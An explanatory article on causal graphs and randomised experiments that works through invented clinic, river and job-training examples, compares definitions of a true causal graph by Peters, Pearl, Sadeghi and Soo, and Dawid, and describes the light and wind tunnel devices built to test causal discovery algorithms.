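# True causal graphs: defining them by randomised experiments and testing them against real interventions

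## Causal graphs, interventions and randomised experiments

A causal graph is a diagram of what influences what. Each point stands for a variable, which is anything that can take different values, such as the temperature of a room or whether a patient took a drug. An arrow from one point to another means that the first variable is a direct cause of the second. Epidemiologists, economists and biologists use these graphs to predict what would happen if somebody changed one of the variables. In a randomised experiment, researchers find out by actually changing it. A true causal graph is roughly one whose predictions agree with the results of randomised experiments.

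### Variables and arrows

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate the basic vocabulary with a job-training programme. L is a person's education and motivation beforehand, A is whether the person enrols, and Y is whether the person has a job afterwards. Motivated people are more likely to enrol, and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol, so the graph has arrows from L to A and from L to Y. A third arrow, from A to Y, represents any effect of the training itself.

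The parents of a variable are the variables with arrows pointing directly into it, so the parents of Y are L and A. The descendants of a variable are all the variables reached from it by following arrows forwards, so A and Y are descendants of L. A graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, if no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. The job-training graph is a DAG, but adding an arrow from Y back to L, to represent the idea that having a job makes people more motivated, would create a cycle.

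Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because an arrow only allows for a direct effect, which may be tiny, whereas a missing arrow rules that effect out. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, the computer scientist Pearl (1995) gives the example of farmers who fumigate soil against eelworms to improve their oat crop. His diagram has no arrow from the eelworm population before treatment to the yield, so he assumes that the early worms can harm the crop only through the worms present later. Pearl takes that assumption from people who know the subject, and his method does not check it.

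### The Markov property

Missing arrows in a DAG imply independences that can be checked in data. Two variables are independent if learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Two variables that are linked overall can still be independent *given* a third, meaning that the link disappears among cases where the third has the same value. Three small patterns of arrows cover everything that a DAG implies about independence.

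In a chain, one variable influences another through a middle variable. For example, rain makes the road wet, and the wet road lengthens a car's braking distance. Rain and braking distance are therefore correlated. But if a driver already knows how wet the road is, knowing whether the water came from rain or a burst pipe doesn't help predict the braking distance.

In a fork, one variable influences two others. Forré and Mooij (2025), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Causality*, plot chocolate consumption against Nobel prizes per head across countries and find a correlation of 0.69. One explanation they list is national wealth, which pays for both laboratories and chocolate. If wealth were the whole explanation, the correlation would vanish among equally wealthy countries.

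A collider is the pattern in which two arrows meet at the same variable. It behaves the other way round, because knowing the common effect can make two unrelated causes related. Suppose a car fails to start if its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and only then. Each fault is present on one morning in ten, independently of the other. Before the owner tries to start the car, the chance of a flat battery is 10%, whether or not the tank is empty. Once the car has failed to start, that chance is about 53%, and it rises to 100% if the owner finds petrol in the tank.

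Longer paths combine these patterns. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of some chain or fork on the path. It also blocks the path if there is a collider on it and the set contains neither the collider nor any of the collider's descendants. A probability distribution has the Markov property with respect to a DAG when the following always holds: if a set blocks every path between two variables, those variables are independent given that set. Under mild technical conditions this amounts to saying that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. It also amounts to a formula for the joint probability of all the variables, called the factorisation:

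p(x₁, …, xₚ) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × p(xₚ | parents of xₚ)

Each variable has one factor, which gives the variable's probabilities for each combination of its parents' values. For the job-training graph, the formula is p(l, a, y) = p(l) × p(a | l) × p(y | l, a).

That last equation holds for any three variables. The graph has an arrow between every pair, so it implies no independences and no data could contradict it. If we deleted the arrow from L to A, the middle factor would become p(a). The graph would then imply that enrolment is independent of motivation, which a survey could show to be false.

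Even a graph with missing arrows may imply the same independences as another graph. Wang and colleagues point out that the chain A → B → C and the fork A ← B → C both imply only that A and C are independent given B, so the independences in a data set cannot distinguish the two graphs.

### Seeing and setting

So far we have discussed only the observational distribution, the joint distribution of the variables when nobody intervenes. Forré and Mooij show how little this distribution may reveal about the effects of interventions, using a thermometer whose needle points either up or down. In their simplified example, the needle is up exactly when the sun is up, so anyone who sees it pointing up can be certain that the sun is up. But if someone pushes the needle up by hand, the sun will still be up only half the time, as it was before.

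Pearl's do-notation marks the difference. The expression p(y | X = x) is the probability of y among cases where X happens to equal x, while p(y | do(X = x)) is the probability of y when something from outside sets X to x. An intervention of this kind is an operation on the model: it replaces the rule by which X gets its value and leaves all the other rules as they were. In the factorisation, that means swapping one factor. Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, state it for the general case in which the new value of Xⱼ comes at random from some chosen distribution p̃:

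p(x₁, …, xₚ | do(Xⱼ = p̃(xⱼ))) = p̃(xⱼ) × the product, over every i other than j, of p(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

The result is an interventional distribution. Fixing Xⱼ at a single value is the special case in which p̃ puts all its probability on that value. In the graph, the intervention removes every arrow into Xⱼ and keeps the rest, so it can change only the descendants of its target. If there is an arrow from sun to needle, pushing the needle replaces p(needle | sun) and correctly leaves p(sun) at one half.

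The job-training graph gives a less obvious example of this, here with invented numbers. L records only whether a person is motivated, and half the population is. Of the motivated people, 80% enrol, compared with 20% of the others. Training raises everyone's chance of a job by ten percentage points, from 60% to 70% for motivated people and from 30% to 40% for the rest.

An observer who compares the two groups finds that 64% of those who enrolled have jobs and only 36% of those who did not, a gap of 28 points. Most of it has nothing to do with training, because four in five of the enrolled were motivated to begin with. To get the effect of setting A, the formula takes the motivated and unmotivated in the proportions in which they occur in the whole population:

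p(y | do(a)) = the sum, over the values l, of p(y | a, l) × p(l)

The formula gives 55% with training and 45% without, so training adds ten percentage points. It uses p(l), whereas the observer's comparison used p(l | a), the mix of people within each group.

### What a coin flip achieves

The calculation worked because L was in the data and the graph was right. Often neither is certain, and a randomised experiment can do without both. The organisers list the people who might take the course, flip a coin for each one, admit those who get heads, and later compare how many in each group have found jobs. (In medicine the steps are the same, except that the people who get tails usually receive a placebo, a dummy treatment that looks like the real one.)

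If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, we can credit the training for two reasons. The jobs came after the coin flips, so they cannot have influenced who got in. And the coin alone decided who got in, so nothing that influences employment also influenced the treatment. Forré and Mooij mention one possible exception in a footnote, an almighty God. Randomising removes the arrow from L to A in the graph, along with any arrows into A from unmeasured influences. Within the experiment, seeing and setting are therefore equivalent. Apart from chance, the people who took the course are motivated in the same proportion as everybody else, and the difference between the groups estimates the same ten points.

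The qualification "apart from chance" matters because a coin does not guarantee that two groups of 40 people contain equally many motivated ones. In any single trial, the groups will probably differ in some way that matters. In *Randomisation is not about balance, nor about homogeneity but about randomness*, Senn (2020) accepts this but denies that it invalidates the analysis. Randomisation ensures that the differences between the groups are due to chance, and a statistician can calculate how large a gap chance is likely to produce.

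The coin flip controls what causes A, but the do-notation also requires the experimenter to set the variable "while not interfering with any other variable", as Peters and colleagues put it. Ideally, the action changes A and affects every other variable only through A. (An action is something that people do in the world, and an intervention is the operation in the model that it is supposed to match.) A randomised action can still fail to meet this requirement. Wang and colleagues mention that giving a treatment may change how patients behave or how they report their symptoms. If patients who know they have received the new drug also start to exercise more, the comparison measures the combined effect of the drug and the exercise.

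Experimenters can get closer to the ideal. In a double-blind trial, for example, neither patients nor doctors know who got which treatment, which keeps that knowledge from affecting the outcome. Other failures are harder to prevent. Some people never take the treatment they are assigned, so the coin determines only what they are offered. Others leave before the end, and if the sickest patients in the placebo group leave, the remaining groups are no longer comparable. For some variables, researchers can even disagree about whether a given action meets the ideal.

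### Two separate histories

The graphs go back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who invented path analysis in 1918. *Wright's path analysis* (Dong, 2024) describes its first prominent example, a 1920 diagram of the inheritance of coat colour in guinea pigs. From it Wright calculated that in a randomly mating group heredity accounted for about 42% of the variation in colour pattern, and irregularities of development for most of the rest. He needed to know the arrows beforehand, and he allowed no feedback loops. In the opening of his 1921 paper, which *Sewall Wright, path analysis and d-separation* (Shipley, 2016) reprints, Wright calls experiments the ideal method of science and recommends path analysis for causes that nobody can control. Statisticians mostly ignored path analysis for decades. In 1960 the economists Strotz and Wold introduced the idea of representing an intervention by deleting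 an equation, and in 1986 James Robins published the formula with the swapped factor. Pearl tied both to graphs in 1995, writing "set" where he later wrote "do".

Experimenters proposed assigning treatments by lot long before there was a modern theory of randomised experiments. In 1648 the Flemish physician Jan Baptista van Helmont challenged his colleagues to divide several hundred feverish paupers by lot, bleed one half, leave him to treat the other, and compare the number of funerals, with 300 florins at stake. The modern theory came out of farming. In a 1923 paper, available in English as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*, Jerzy Neyman assigned to every plot of land the yield that each crop variety *would* give there, although the farmer sees only the yield of the variety he sows. Neyman compared the allocation of varieties to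 drawing balls from urns, but according to *From urn models to box models* he did not literally propose to randomise. Fisher (1926) did propose it in *The arrangement of field experiments*, telling experimenters to arrange their plots "deliberately at random", chiefly so that they could trust their estimates of error.

Fisher ran field trials without a graph, and Wright drew his guinea-pig diagram without randomising anything. A graph drawn without an experiment can fit the observed data and still be wrong about interventions. Reversing the arrow in the thermometer example, so that it runs from needle to sun, gives a graph that fits the observational distribution exactly as well as the original, since each has a single arrow and neither implies any independence. But the reversed graph also predicts that pushing the needle up will make the sun rise. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic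 Perspective* (2014) argues that a causal DAG is justified only to the extent that it models how the world actually behaves in the setting where someone intends to use it. That is surely correct, but it does not specify which behaviour a graph must match to be the right one, or how to check it.

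## The definition of a true causal graph, with a worked example

For Peters and colleagues, the behaviour that a graph has to match is what randomised experiments find. Their definition starts from a collection of probability distributions over the same variables X₁, …, Xₚ. One of these is the observational distribution. The others are experimental distributions, one for every set of variables that somebody might randomise and every way of randomising them. A graph is a true causal graph for this collection if it meets three conditions:

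1. The graph is a DAG.
2. The observational distribution has the Markov property with respect to the graph.
3. For every set J of variables and every choice of randomising distributions, the interventional distribution computed from the graph equals the experimental distribution.

The computation uses the same formula as for a single variable, except that it swaps the factor of every variable in J.

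### What the conditions require

The definition compares the results of randomised experiments with a calculation that uses only the observational distribution and the graph. The graph determines each variable's parents, and therefore which conditional probabilities the calculation carries over from the observational data. The calculation and the experiments must agree on the joint distribution of all the variables, so a graph is not true if it gives the right result for a trial's main outcome but the wrong one for a side effect. They must also agree for interventions on every single variable, every pair, every triple and so on, which would take more experiments than anyone will ever run.

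The Markov condition is logically redundant because the definition already covers the case where J is empty. When no variable is randomised, the formula reduces to the ordinary factorisation, which must then equal the observational distribution, and this requirement is the Markov property. Listing the condition separately is still useful because anyone with observational data can check it before running any experiments.

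The definition requires a DAG, so a graph with a feedback loop can't be a true causal graph, whatever the experiments show. The formula wouldn't work for such a graph anyway. If X and Y are each other's parents, the product p(x | y) × p(y | x) generally adds up to more than one, so it isn't a probability distribution.

Peters and colleagues also assume causal sufficiency, meaning that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two or more measured ones. This assumption is separate from the three conditions on the graph, but when it fails, often no graph meets all three.

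So far this is pure mathematics, and the experimental distributions could be any list of numbers. Peters and colleagues call it "a small step" from there to the real world. A graph is the true causal graph of a data-generating process, such as the way a clinic treats its patients, if the experimental distributions are the ones we would get by actually randomising the variables.

The step is small only if people know what it would mean to randomise each variable. Peters and colleagues expect most people to agree about this for medical treatments, and fewer to agree for something like a person's tolerance. They leave the philosophy to others and suggest an extra requirement, that "most people agree on what a randomized experiment should look like". This matters because researchers who have different experiments in mind also have different experimental distributions in mind, and the same graph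 can be true for one distribution and false for another. Agreement is still an odd condition to add to a mathematical definition, and a majority can agree on a bad design.

### A drug that doctors give mostly to severe cases

Here is an example with invented numbers. Half of a clinic's patients are severely ill (Z = 1) and the other half mildly ill (Z = 0). Doctors give a drug (X = 1) to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Y records whether the patient recovers. Out of 1,000 patients, the clinic counts:

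| | Patients | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, drug | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Severe, no drug | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Mild, drug | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Mild, no drug | 400 | 280 | 70% |

Of the 500 treated patients, 290 (58%) recover. Of the 500 untreated patients, 310 (62%) recover. The totals make the drug look slightly harmful, even though treated patients recover at a rate 20 percentage points higher than untreated ones among both the severe cases and the mild cases.

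Suppose that severity influences both the treatment and the recovery, and that the drug influences the recovery. The graph is then Z → X, Z → Y, X → Y, and the factorisation is p(z) × p(x | z) × p(y | x, z). Randomising the drug replaces p(x | z) and leaves the other two factors alone. Half the patients in each arm of a trial would be severe cases, so the graph predicts these recovery rates:

- with the drug: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70
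- without it: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50

Now reverse the arrow between severity and the drug, so that it runs from X to Z. The factorisation becomes p(x) × p(z | x) × p(y | x, z), which reproduces the clinic's table just as exactly. But X no longer has any parents, so randomising it replaces only p(x). The calculation carries over p(z | x) from the clinic, where 80% of the treated patients and 20% of the untreated ones are severe cases:

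- with the drug: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58
- without it: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62

These are the clinic's own totals. If the reversed graph is true, the crude comparison is right and the drug does a little harm. This could happen if the clinic measures severity a week after treatment, because the drug could help patients directly while also making many of them sicker by the time of the measurement. The table doesn't record when the clinic measured severity.

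A trial easily distinguishes the two graphs. If researchers assign 500 patients to the drug and 500 to no drug by coin flips, the original graph predicts about 350 recoveries with the drug and 250 without it, while the reversed graph predicts about 290 and 310. The two predictions for the difference in recovery rate between the arms are 24 percentage points apart, and chance typically shifts that difference by about three points. The researchers could also compare severity, since the original graph predicts that half the patients in each arm are severe cases, while the reversed graph predicts 80% in the drug arm and 20% in the other.

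There are other candidates, but not many. In the clinic's data each pair of variables is dependent, and stays dependent when the third is held fixed, so a graph with a missing arrow would violate the Markov property. That leaves the six ways of drawing three arrows without a loop, and between them they make only three different predictions about recovery:

| Graphs with all three arrows | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
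|---|---|---|
| Severity before drug, drug before recovery (one graph) | 70% | 50% |
| Drug before both of the others (two graphs) | 58% | 62% |
| Recovery before drug (three graphs) | 60% | 60% |

A trial that finds 70% and 50% therefore eliminates five of the six. One that found 65% and 45%, with enough patients to rule out chance, would eliminate all six, and these three variables would have no true causal graph. (Without a record of severity, the drug and recovery alone would have no true graph even if the trial found 70% and 50%, because severity would then be a hidden common cause.)

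Ruling out the other five graphs does not quite verify the sixth, because condition 3 also covers experiments that randomise severity. For those experiments, the surviving graph predicts that 46% of the people assigned to severe illness would recover, against 74% of those assigned to mild illness. No doctor will run that experiment, and it isn't obvious how one could. We can therefore accept the surviving graph after a single trial only if we already believe that *some* graph over these three variables is true.

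### Idle arrows and cancelling paths

The clinic's data have only one true graph, but often there are several. Suppose the clinic also records whether each patient's bed is on the left or the right of the ward, which is decided by a coin flip and affects nothing. We can add an arrow from bed to recovery without changing any predictions, since the recovery rate for a given severity and treatment is the same on both sides. The graph with this idle arrow meets all three conditions, so it is also true. For two unrelated coins, the graph with no arrow is true, and so are the two graphs with one arrow, which point in opposite directions.

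Causal minimality excludes unnecessary arrows. It requires that deleting any arrow from the graph would violate the Markov property. Peters and colleagues show that this is equivalent to requiring, for each arrow, that the parent still carries information about the child once we know the child's other parents. The arrow from bed to recovery fails this test. All three arrows in the drug example pass because severity changes the chance of treatment from 20% to 80%, the drug changes the recovery rate by 20 points at either level of severity, and severity changes it by 40 points with or without the drug.

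Proposition 7 in the same paper shows that exactly one true graph is minimal, as long as the observational distribution has a density (for discrete variables, this just means ordinary probabilities). Every other true graph consists of the minimal graph plus some idle arrows.

The proof shows that if two true graphs disagree about an arrow, the arrow does nothing. Call the graphs G and H, and take some variable Y. Suppose that A is a parent of Y in both graphs, B is a parent only in G, and C is a parent only in H. Now imagine an experiment that sets A, B and C to the values a, b and c. From G we compute that the probability of y in this experiment is p(y | a, b). From H we compute p(y | a, c). Both graphs are true, so both expressions equal what the experiment finds, and therefore each other:

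p(y | a, b) = p(y | a, c), for all values of b and c

The left side doesn't depend on c and the right side doesn't depend on b, so both sides equal p(y | a), and we can delete the arrows from B and C. Repeating this for every variable leaves a graph with at most the arrows that G and H share. This graph still has the Markov property and makes the same predictions, so it is true too. A given set of variables has only finitely many graphs, so the process must end at a single smallest one.

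The argument needs the values of A, B and C to occur together in the data, and Peters and colleagues restrict it to points where the density is positive. If B were always an exact copy of C, the equation would cover only the cases where b and c are equal, so it would not follow that both arrows are idle.

Minimality has a more surprising consequence when two effects cancel. Suppose that rain raises a river and also prompts a keeper to close a sluice gate upstream. Each centimetre of rain raises the river by 6 centimetres directly. It also leads the keeper to close the gate by two notches, and each notch lowers the river by 3 centimetres. Measured from their usual values:

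gate = 2 × rain + the keeper's own variations

level = 6 × rain − 3 × gate + other influences

If we substitute the first equation into the second, the rain cancels out, because the keeper takes away the same 6 centimetres that the rain adds. The level is therefore independent of the rain. The true graph over all three variables still needs the arrow from rain to level, because rain raises the river when the gate is locked in place.

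If nobody records the gate, the true graphs over rain and level depend on how much of the rain's effect the gate cancels. Peters and colleagues consider this situation in general terms. If the keeper closes the gate by only one notch per centimetre, some effect of the rain remains, and the only true graph is the arrow from rain to level. If the cancellation is exact, the graph with no arrows is also true, because the level doesn't respond to the rain whether we observe the rain or randomise it. The arrow from level to rain is then true too, for the same reason that either arrow between two unrelated coins is. Of these three graphs, minimality selects the one with no arrows.

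The graph over rain and river level has no arrow between them because, with the keeper at work in the background, more rain does not change how high the river stands, and that is all an experiment on these two variables could measure. A true graph is always true of a particular list of variables. We can't find the minimal graph for a shorter list from the graph for a longer one alone, because the graph over rain, gate and level has the same three arrows whether the keeper overcorrects for the rain, undercorrects or gets it exactly right.

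Cancellation also misleads people who rely on observational data. A distribution is *faithful* to a graph if the graph implies every independence in the distribution. Many methods for inferring graphs from data assume faithfulness, and exact cancellation violates it, because the three-arrow graph does not imply that rain and level are independent. For such cases, Peters and colleagues construct a rival graph, here rain → gate ← level, and show how to tune it to generate exactly the same distribution. If all three random terms in the river example have variance 1, the rival equation is gate = 2 × rain − 0.3 × level + a random term with variance 0.1, and the level is just a random term with variance 10.

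The rival graph has one fewer arrow, and the distribution is faithful to it, so a method that assumes faithfulness would choose it. Minimality can't decide between the two graphs, because both are minimal. Neither is contained in the other, and neither could lose an arrow and still fit the distribution. Closing the gate by one more notch distinguishes them, because it lowers the river by 3 centimetres in the original model and has no effect on the river in the rival. Minimality can choose only among the graphs that the experiments haven't ruled out.

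### What no experiment settles

The equations for the gate and the level belong to a structural equation model. Such a model has one equation for each variable, which computes the variable from its parents and its own noise term. The noise terms are independent. In the model's graph, arrows run from the variables on the right of each equation to the one on the left. Peters and colleagues show with a small example that a model contains more information than its graph and all the experimental distributions combined.

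Let X₁ and X₂ be fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let the noise N be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. When the coins differ, X₃ copies X₂ if N is 0 and copies X₁ otherwise. When they agree, model A sets X₃ to N, whereas model B sets it to 2 − N. The table gives the value of X₃ for two settings of the coins:

| Noise N | X₁ = 1, X₂ = 0 (both models) | X₁ = 0, X₂ = 0 (model A) | X₁ = 0, X₂ = 0 (model B) |
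|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In both models, X₃ is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 when the coins agree. The models therefore have the same observational distribution, the same distribution under every intervention, and the same minimal true graph, X₁ → X₃ ← X₂. Suppose we see X₁ = 1, X₂ = 0 and X₃ = 0, and want to know what X₃ would have been if X₁ had been 0. These values imply that N was 0. If we keep N at 0 and change X₁ to 0, X₃ is 0 in model A and 2 in model B.

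This is a counterfactual question, about what would have happened in a case where we know what did happen. To settle it by experiment, we would have to run the same case twice with the same noise. Courts face similar questions. Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, mentions a person who sues a drug company because she developed a harmful condition after taking its drug. Clinical trials can show how much more common the condition is among people who take the drug, but the court needs to know whether she would have stayed healthy without it. Dawid explains that data can generally provide only upper and lower limits on the probability that the drug was responsible, and that measuring more variables sometimes brings the limits closer together.

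Suppose the clinic's trial finds that 70% of patients recover with the drug and 50% without it. At least 20% of all patients must be people who recover only with the drug, because otherwise the gap between the two rates would be less than 20 points. At most 50% can be patients of this kind, because the other 50% recover without it. So among the 70% who recover with the drug, the share who recover because of it is somewhere between 29% (20 out of 70) and 71% (50 out of 70).

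Knowing the severity narrows the limits. Among mild cases, 70% recover without the drug, so at most 30% can be people who need it. Among severe cases the maximum is still 50%, since only 50% recover with the drug. The average maximum is 40% and the minimum stays at 20%, so the limits become 29% and 57%. The clinic can't narrow them further by learning more about these three variables, even though the graph is true and every probability is known exactly.

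A fully specified structural equation model would give a single figure, but that figure would depend on the choice of model, which no data could confirm. In *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Richardson and Robins (2023) object on similar grounds to the independent noise terms in Pearl's structural models. They consider the independence untestable, and point out that it lets people compute causal quantities that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could identify. In their view, this breaks the link between experiments and causal inference. Peters and colleagues use structural equations to find graphs, but don't claim to predict counterfactuals with them. Their definition of a true graph uses only distributions that an experiment could produce, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

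### Pearl's earlier definition

Pearl had already defined a graph by its experimental predictions in his 2000 book *Causality*, and called it a causal Bayesian network. In *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl restate the definition and prove that it is equivalent to several others. They start with the distributions that result from fixing any set of variables at any values, including the observational distribution, where no variable is fixed. They initially require only that a fixed variable takes the value it was set to. A DAG is compatible with these distributions if, for every intervention, deleting the fixed variables' factors from the factorisation gives the distribution produced by that intervention.

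Pearl's definition is very close to the definition of a true causal graph. His fixes variables and the later one randomises them, but the difference hardly matters for discrete variables, because a randomised experiment is a mixture of experiments that fix values. Peters and colleagues mainly add the word "true", the step to an actual process, and the proof that minimality leaves one graph.

One of the equivalent versions is easier to apply when a graph fails. It requires that the distribution under every intervention has the Markov property, and that each variable's probabilities given its parents stay the same when somebody intervenes on other variables. This lets us locate the mistake in the reversed drug graph. Suppose that the original graph is true and the researchers run the trial. Severe cases on the drug still recover 50% of the time, and the other three recovery rates in the clinic's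 table don't change either, so p(y | x, z), which both graphs contain, meets the requirement. But p(z | x) changes, because 80% of the treated patients in the clinic were severe cases and only 50% are in the trial. The mistake is therefore the reversed graph's arrow from treatment to severity, while its probabilities for recovery given severity and treatment are correct.

In another version of the definition, a missing arrow from X to Y means that changing X while holding every other variable fixed does not change the distribution of Y. Bareinboim and colleagues find this closer to how scientists think about experiments, where somebody "wriggles" one variable and watches another. In the river example, the researchers would lock the gate, vary the rain and see the level change, so the arrow from rain to level must stay.

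The missing-arrow condition isn't sufficient by itself. If a graph's only arrow runs from A to B, the condition doesn't limit what happens to B when somebody sets A, because no arrow is missing in that direction. The definition must therefore also require that a variable has the same distribution whether its parents are set to certain values or observed to have them. It must also require that if neither of two variables has a direct effect on Y, changing both together has no direct effect on Y.

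### Deriving the graph from experiments

All these definitions begin with a graph that someone proposes and then tests. Sadeghi and Soo (2023), in *Axiomatization of Interventional Probability Distributions*, instead begin with one experimental distribution for each variable, obtained by randomising that variable alone. They use these distributions to work out which variables cause which, and then build the graph from those causes, without assuming a graph or a structural model at the start.

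Making somebody smoke affects the colour of their teeth, for instance, but whitening their teeth doesn't affect whether they smoke, so only smoking counts as a cause. Sadeghi and Soo use the conditional independences in the experimental distributions to distinguish direct causes from indirect ones. They don't need observational data, but if such data are available, further axioms specify how they must fit with the experiments.

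Pearl includes the Markov property in his definition, as do Peters and colleagues. This theory instead derives it from the axioms and some assumptions about how independences combine. The graph also needn't be a DAG, since it can contain loops, as well as double-headed arrows that stand for hidden common causes. So a set of variables with no true causal graph as Peters and colleagues define it may still have a graph in this theory.

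However, the axioms exclude some cases that the other definitions allow. A central axiom says that causes are transitive, so if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. The river with the perfect keeper violates this, because rain moves the gate and the gate changes the river's level, yet randomising the rain leaves the level unchanged. Sadeghi and Soo show that faithfulness guarantees transitivity, but exact cancellation, as in the river example, violates faithfulness. They also acknowledge that experiments on one variable at a time can misidentify direct causes, but only in certain graphs more complicated than a DAG. In the clinic example, their approach would still require randomising severity, which nobody can do.

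### Putting the experiment into the graph

Dawid avoids that requirement. He objects to the usual explanation that an arrow in a causal graph stands for a direct cause, because nobody can check whether such a graph is right without first knowing, independently of the graph, what a direct cause is. He finds almost no work that tries to define one, and names Sadeghi and Soo's paper as the exception. He starts instead from the difference between observing and intervening, and represents it as a node in the graph.

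For the clinic, he would add a point F with an arrow from F to the drug. F has three possible values: the researchers give the drug, the researchers withhold it, or the doctors decide as usual. Dawid calls these regimes. F has no probability distribution, since it records how the drug came to be given or not given, and the researchers choose that. But we can still ask whether another variable's probabilities change from one regime to another, and treat "they don't" as a kind of independence. Read in this way, the original drug graph with F added makes two causal assumptions:

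- Severity is independent of the regime. The trial contains the same proportion of severe cases as the clinic.
- Given the drug and the severity, recovery is independent of the regime. A severe case on the drug has the same 50% chance of recovery whether a doctor or a coin made the decision.

These two assumptions are enough to derive 70% and 50% from the clinic's table. The reversed graph with F added instead implies that severity is independent of the regime *given the drug*, so 80% of treated patients would be severe cases in the trial too. The two graphs imply different independences only when F is included, because without it neither graph implies any.

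Dawid (2021), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, examines when such assumptions are justified, and separates the treatment a person would have received anyway from the treatment they actually get. Richardson and Robins, who reformulate his theory, state a condition that connects the two: an intervention that gives the drug to people who would have received it anyway changes nothing. The clinic's numbers fit this condition. Doctors would have treated half the patients, mostly severe cases, and 58% of these recover on the drug in the trial, just as they did in the clinic. The other half are mostly mild cases, and 82% of them recover if the trial gives them the drug (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9). The average of 58% and 82% is 70%, as the graph predicts.

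Other researchers have used the extra point. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) uses it to express "X is a cause of Y" as a statement about conditional independence. *Causal discernment and the direction of clinical research* (2026) applies it to medicine, where an arrow from the regime to a variable means that the variable's response to its parents may differ between regimes. In *Causation and decision*, Pearl (2022) considers Dawid's framework compatible with ordinary causal graphs in many respects.

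Pearl and Dawid differ on which variables need interventions. Pearl assumes that we could, in principle, intervene on every variable in the graph, and Peters and colleagues assume the same when they let J be any set of variables. Attaching a regime point to every variable gives Pearl's kind of graph, and Dawid shows that reversing any arrow then changes what the graph implies. But Dawid attaches regime points only where an intervention would be meaningful and relevant. In the clinic example, only the drug gets one, so we don't have to explain what it would mean to randomise severity.

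This makes the graph easier to justify but gives it less content. With a regime point only on the drug, the arrow from severity to the drug no longer means that severity influences the doctors. The same two assumptions would hold if severity and treatment only had a common cause, such as the patient's age, provided that age had no separate effect on recovery. The trial results would be 70% and 50% either way, which may be all that matters to someone deciding whether to prescribe the drug. But someone who wants to know how the clinic works would also need to know whether severity influences the doctors. Dawid's graph leaves that open, while a true causal graph would have to show it.

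## Two laboratory devices whose graphs were checked by randomised trials

A machine's settings, unlike the severity of a patient's illness, are easy to randomise. In *The Causal Chambers* (2024), Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann describe two computer-controlled devices they built at ETH Zürich, a light tunnel and a wind tunnel. (Peters also co-wrote the definition of a true causal graph.) The devices supply test data for causal discovery algorithms, which infer causal graphs from data. Researchers often have to test these algorithms on simulations, because they rarely know the graph behind real data.

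### What the computer sets and what it measures

The light tunnel has a lamp at one end and, further along, two polarisers, which are filters that let through light vibrating in one direction. Motors turn the polarisers, and sensors measure the light before, between and after them. The brightness behind both filters depends on the squared cosine of the angle between them, so turning one 60 degrees out of line with the other cuts the light to about a quarter.

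Without its camera, the light tunnel has 38 variables. The computer sets 29 of them: the lamp's red, green and blue brightness, the two polariser angles, the brightness of six small LEDs beside the sensors, and 18 sensor parameters such as exposure times. The other nine are readings of light, angle and electric current. The wind tunnel has 21 settings, including the power of its two fans and the position of a hatch, and 11 readings from barometers, a microphone and other sensors.

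In the standard configuration, the user chooses all the settings, and every arrow runs from a setting to a reading. The light tunnel's graph has 57 arrows and the wind tunnel's has 42. Some are obvious, like the arrows from the three lamp colours to the light sensors. A less obvious example is that each fan's power slightly affects the current the other fan draws, because the fans share a power supply.

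Intervening on a setting means giving it a new value. Gamella and colleagues define an intervention on a reading as overwriting the number that the sensor reports, which leaves the light or the air unchanged. This definition guarantees that readings have no effects in the standard configuration. If someone instead raised a light reading by shining a torch into the tunnel, some of that light might reach the other sensors and change the result of the experiment.

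### The trial behind each arrow

Gamella and colleagues call a directed graph a ground-truth graph if every arrow in it stands for a real effect. For an arrow from Xᵢ to Xⱼ, there must be two ways of setting all the variables other than Xⱼ, call them a and b, which differ only in the value of Xᵢ and lead to different distributions of Xⱼ some time T later:

P(Xⱼ at time t + T | do(the others = a at time t)) ≠ P(Xⱼ at time t + T | do(the others = b at time t))

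Nobody can apply both a and b at the same moment, so the computer switches between them at random. Before the trial, the researchers choose a, b, the delay T and the number of readings. The computer then repeats four steps:

1. Wait for a random time of up to one second.
2. Flip a virtual coin and set the variables to a or b accordingly.
3. Wait T seconds.
4. Record Xⱼ.

At the end, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the readings taken under a with those taken under b. It calculates the share of each group that lies below each possible value and takes the largest gap between the two shares. The test can therefore detect a change in spread even if the average stays the same. This matters for settings such as the oversampling rate, which is the number of raw measurements a sensor averages into one reading. A higher rate mainly makes the readings less noisy.

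The test is valid under two assumptions. The first is that a reading depends only on the latest settings, not on earlier settings or readings. The wind tunnel can violate this assumption because a fan at zero power stops sending a speed signal, so the computer keeps reporting the last speed it measured. A trial that switched a fan off would then record the effect of an earlier setting. The second assumption is that the same settings always produce the same distribution of readings. The barometer readings violate it over long periods because the weather changes, but much less when they are taken close together. The coin flips also help, since a slow change in the weather affects both groups about equally.

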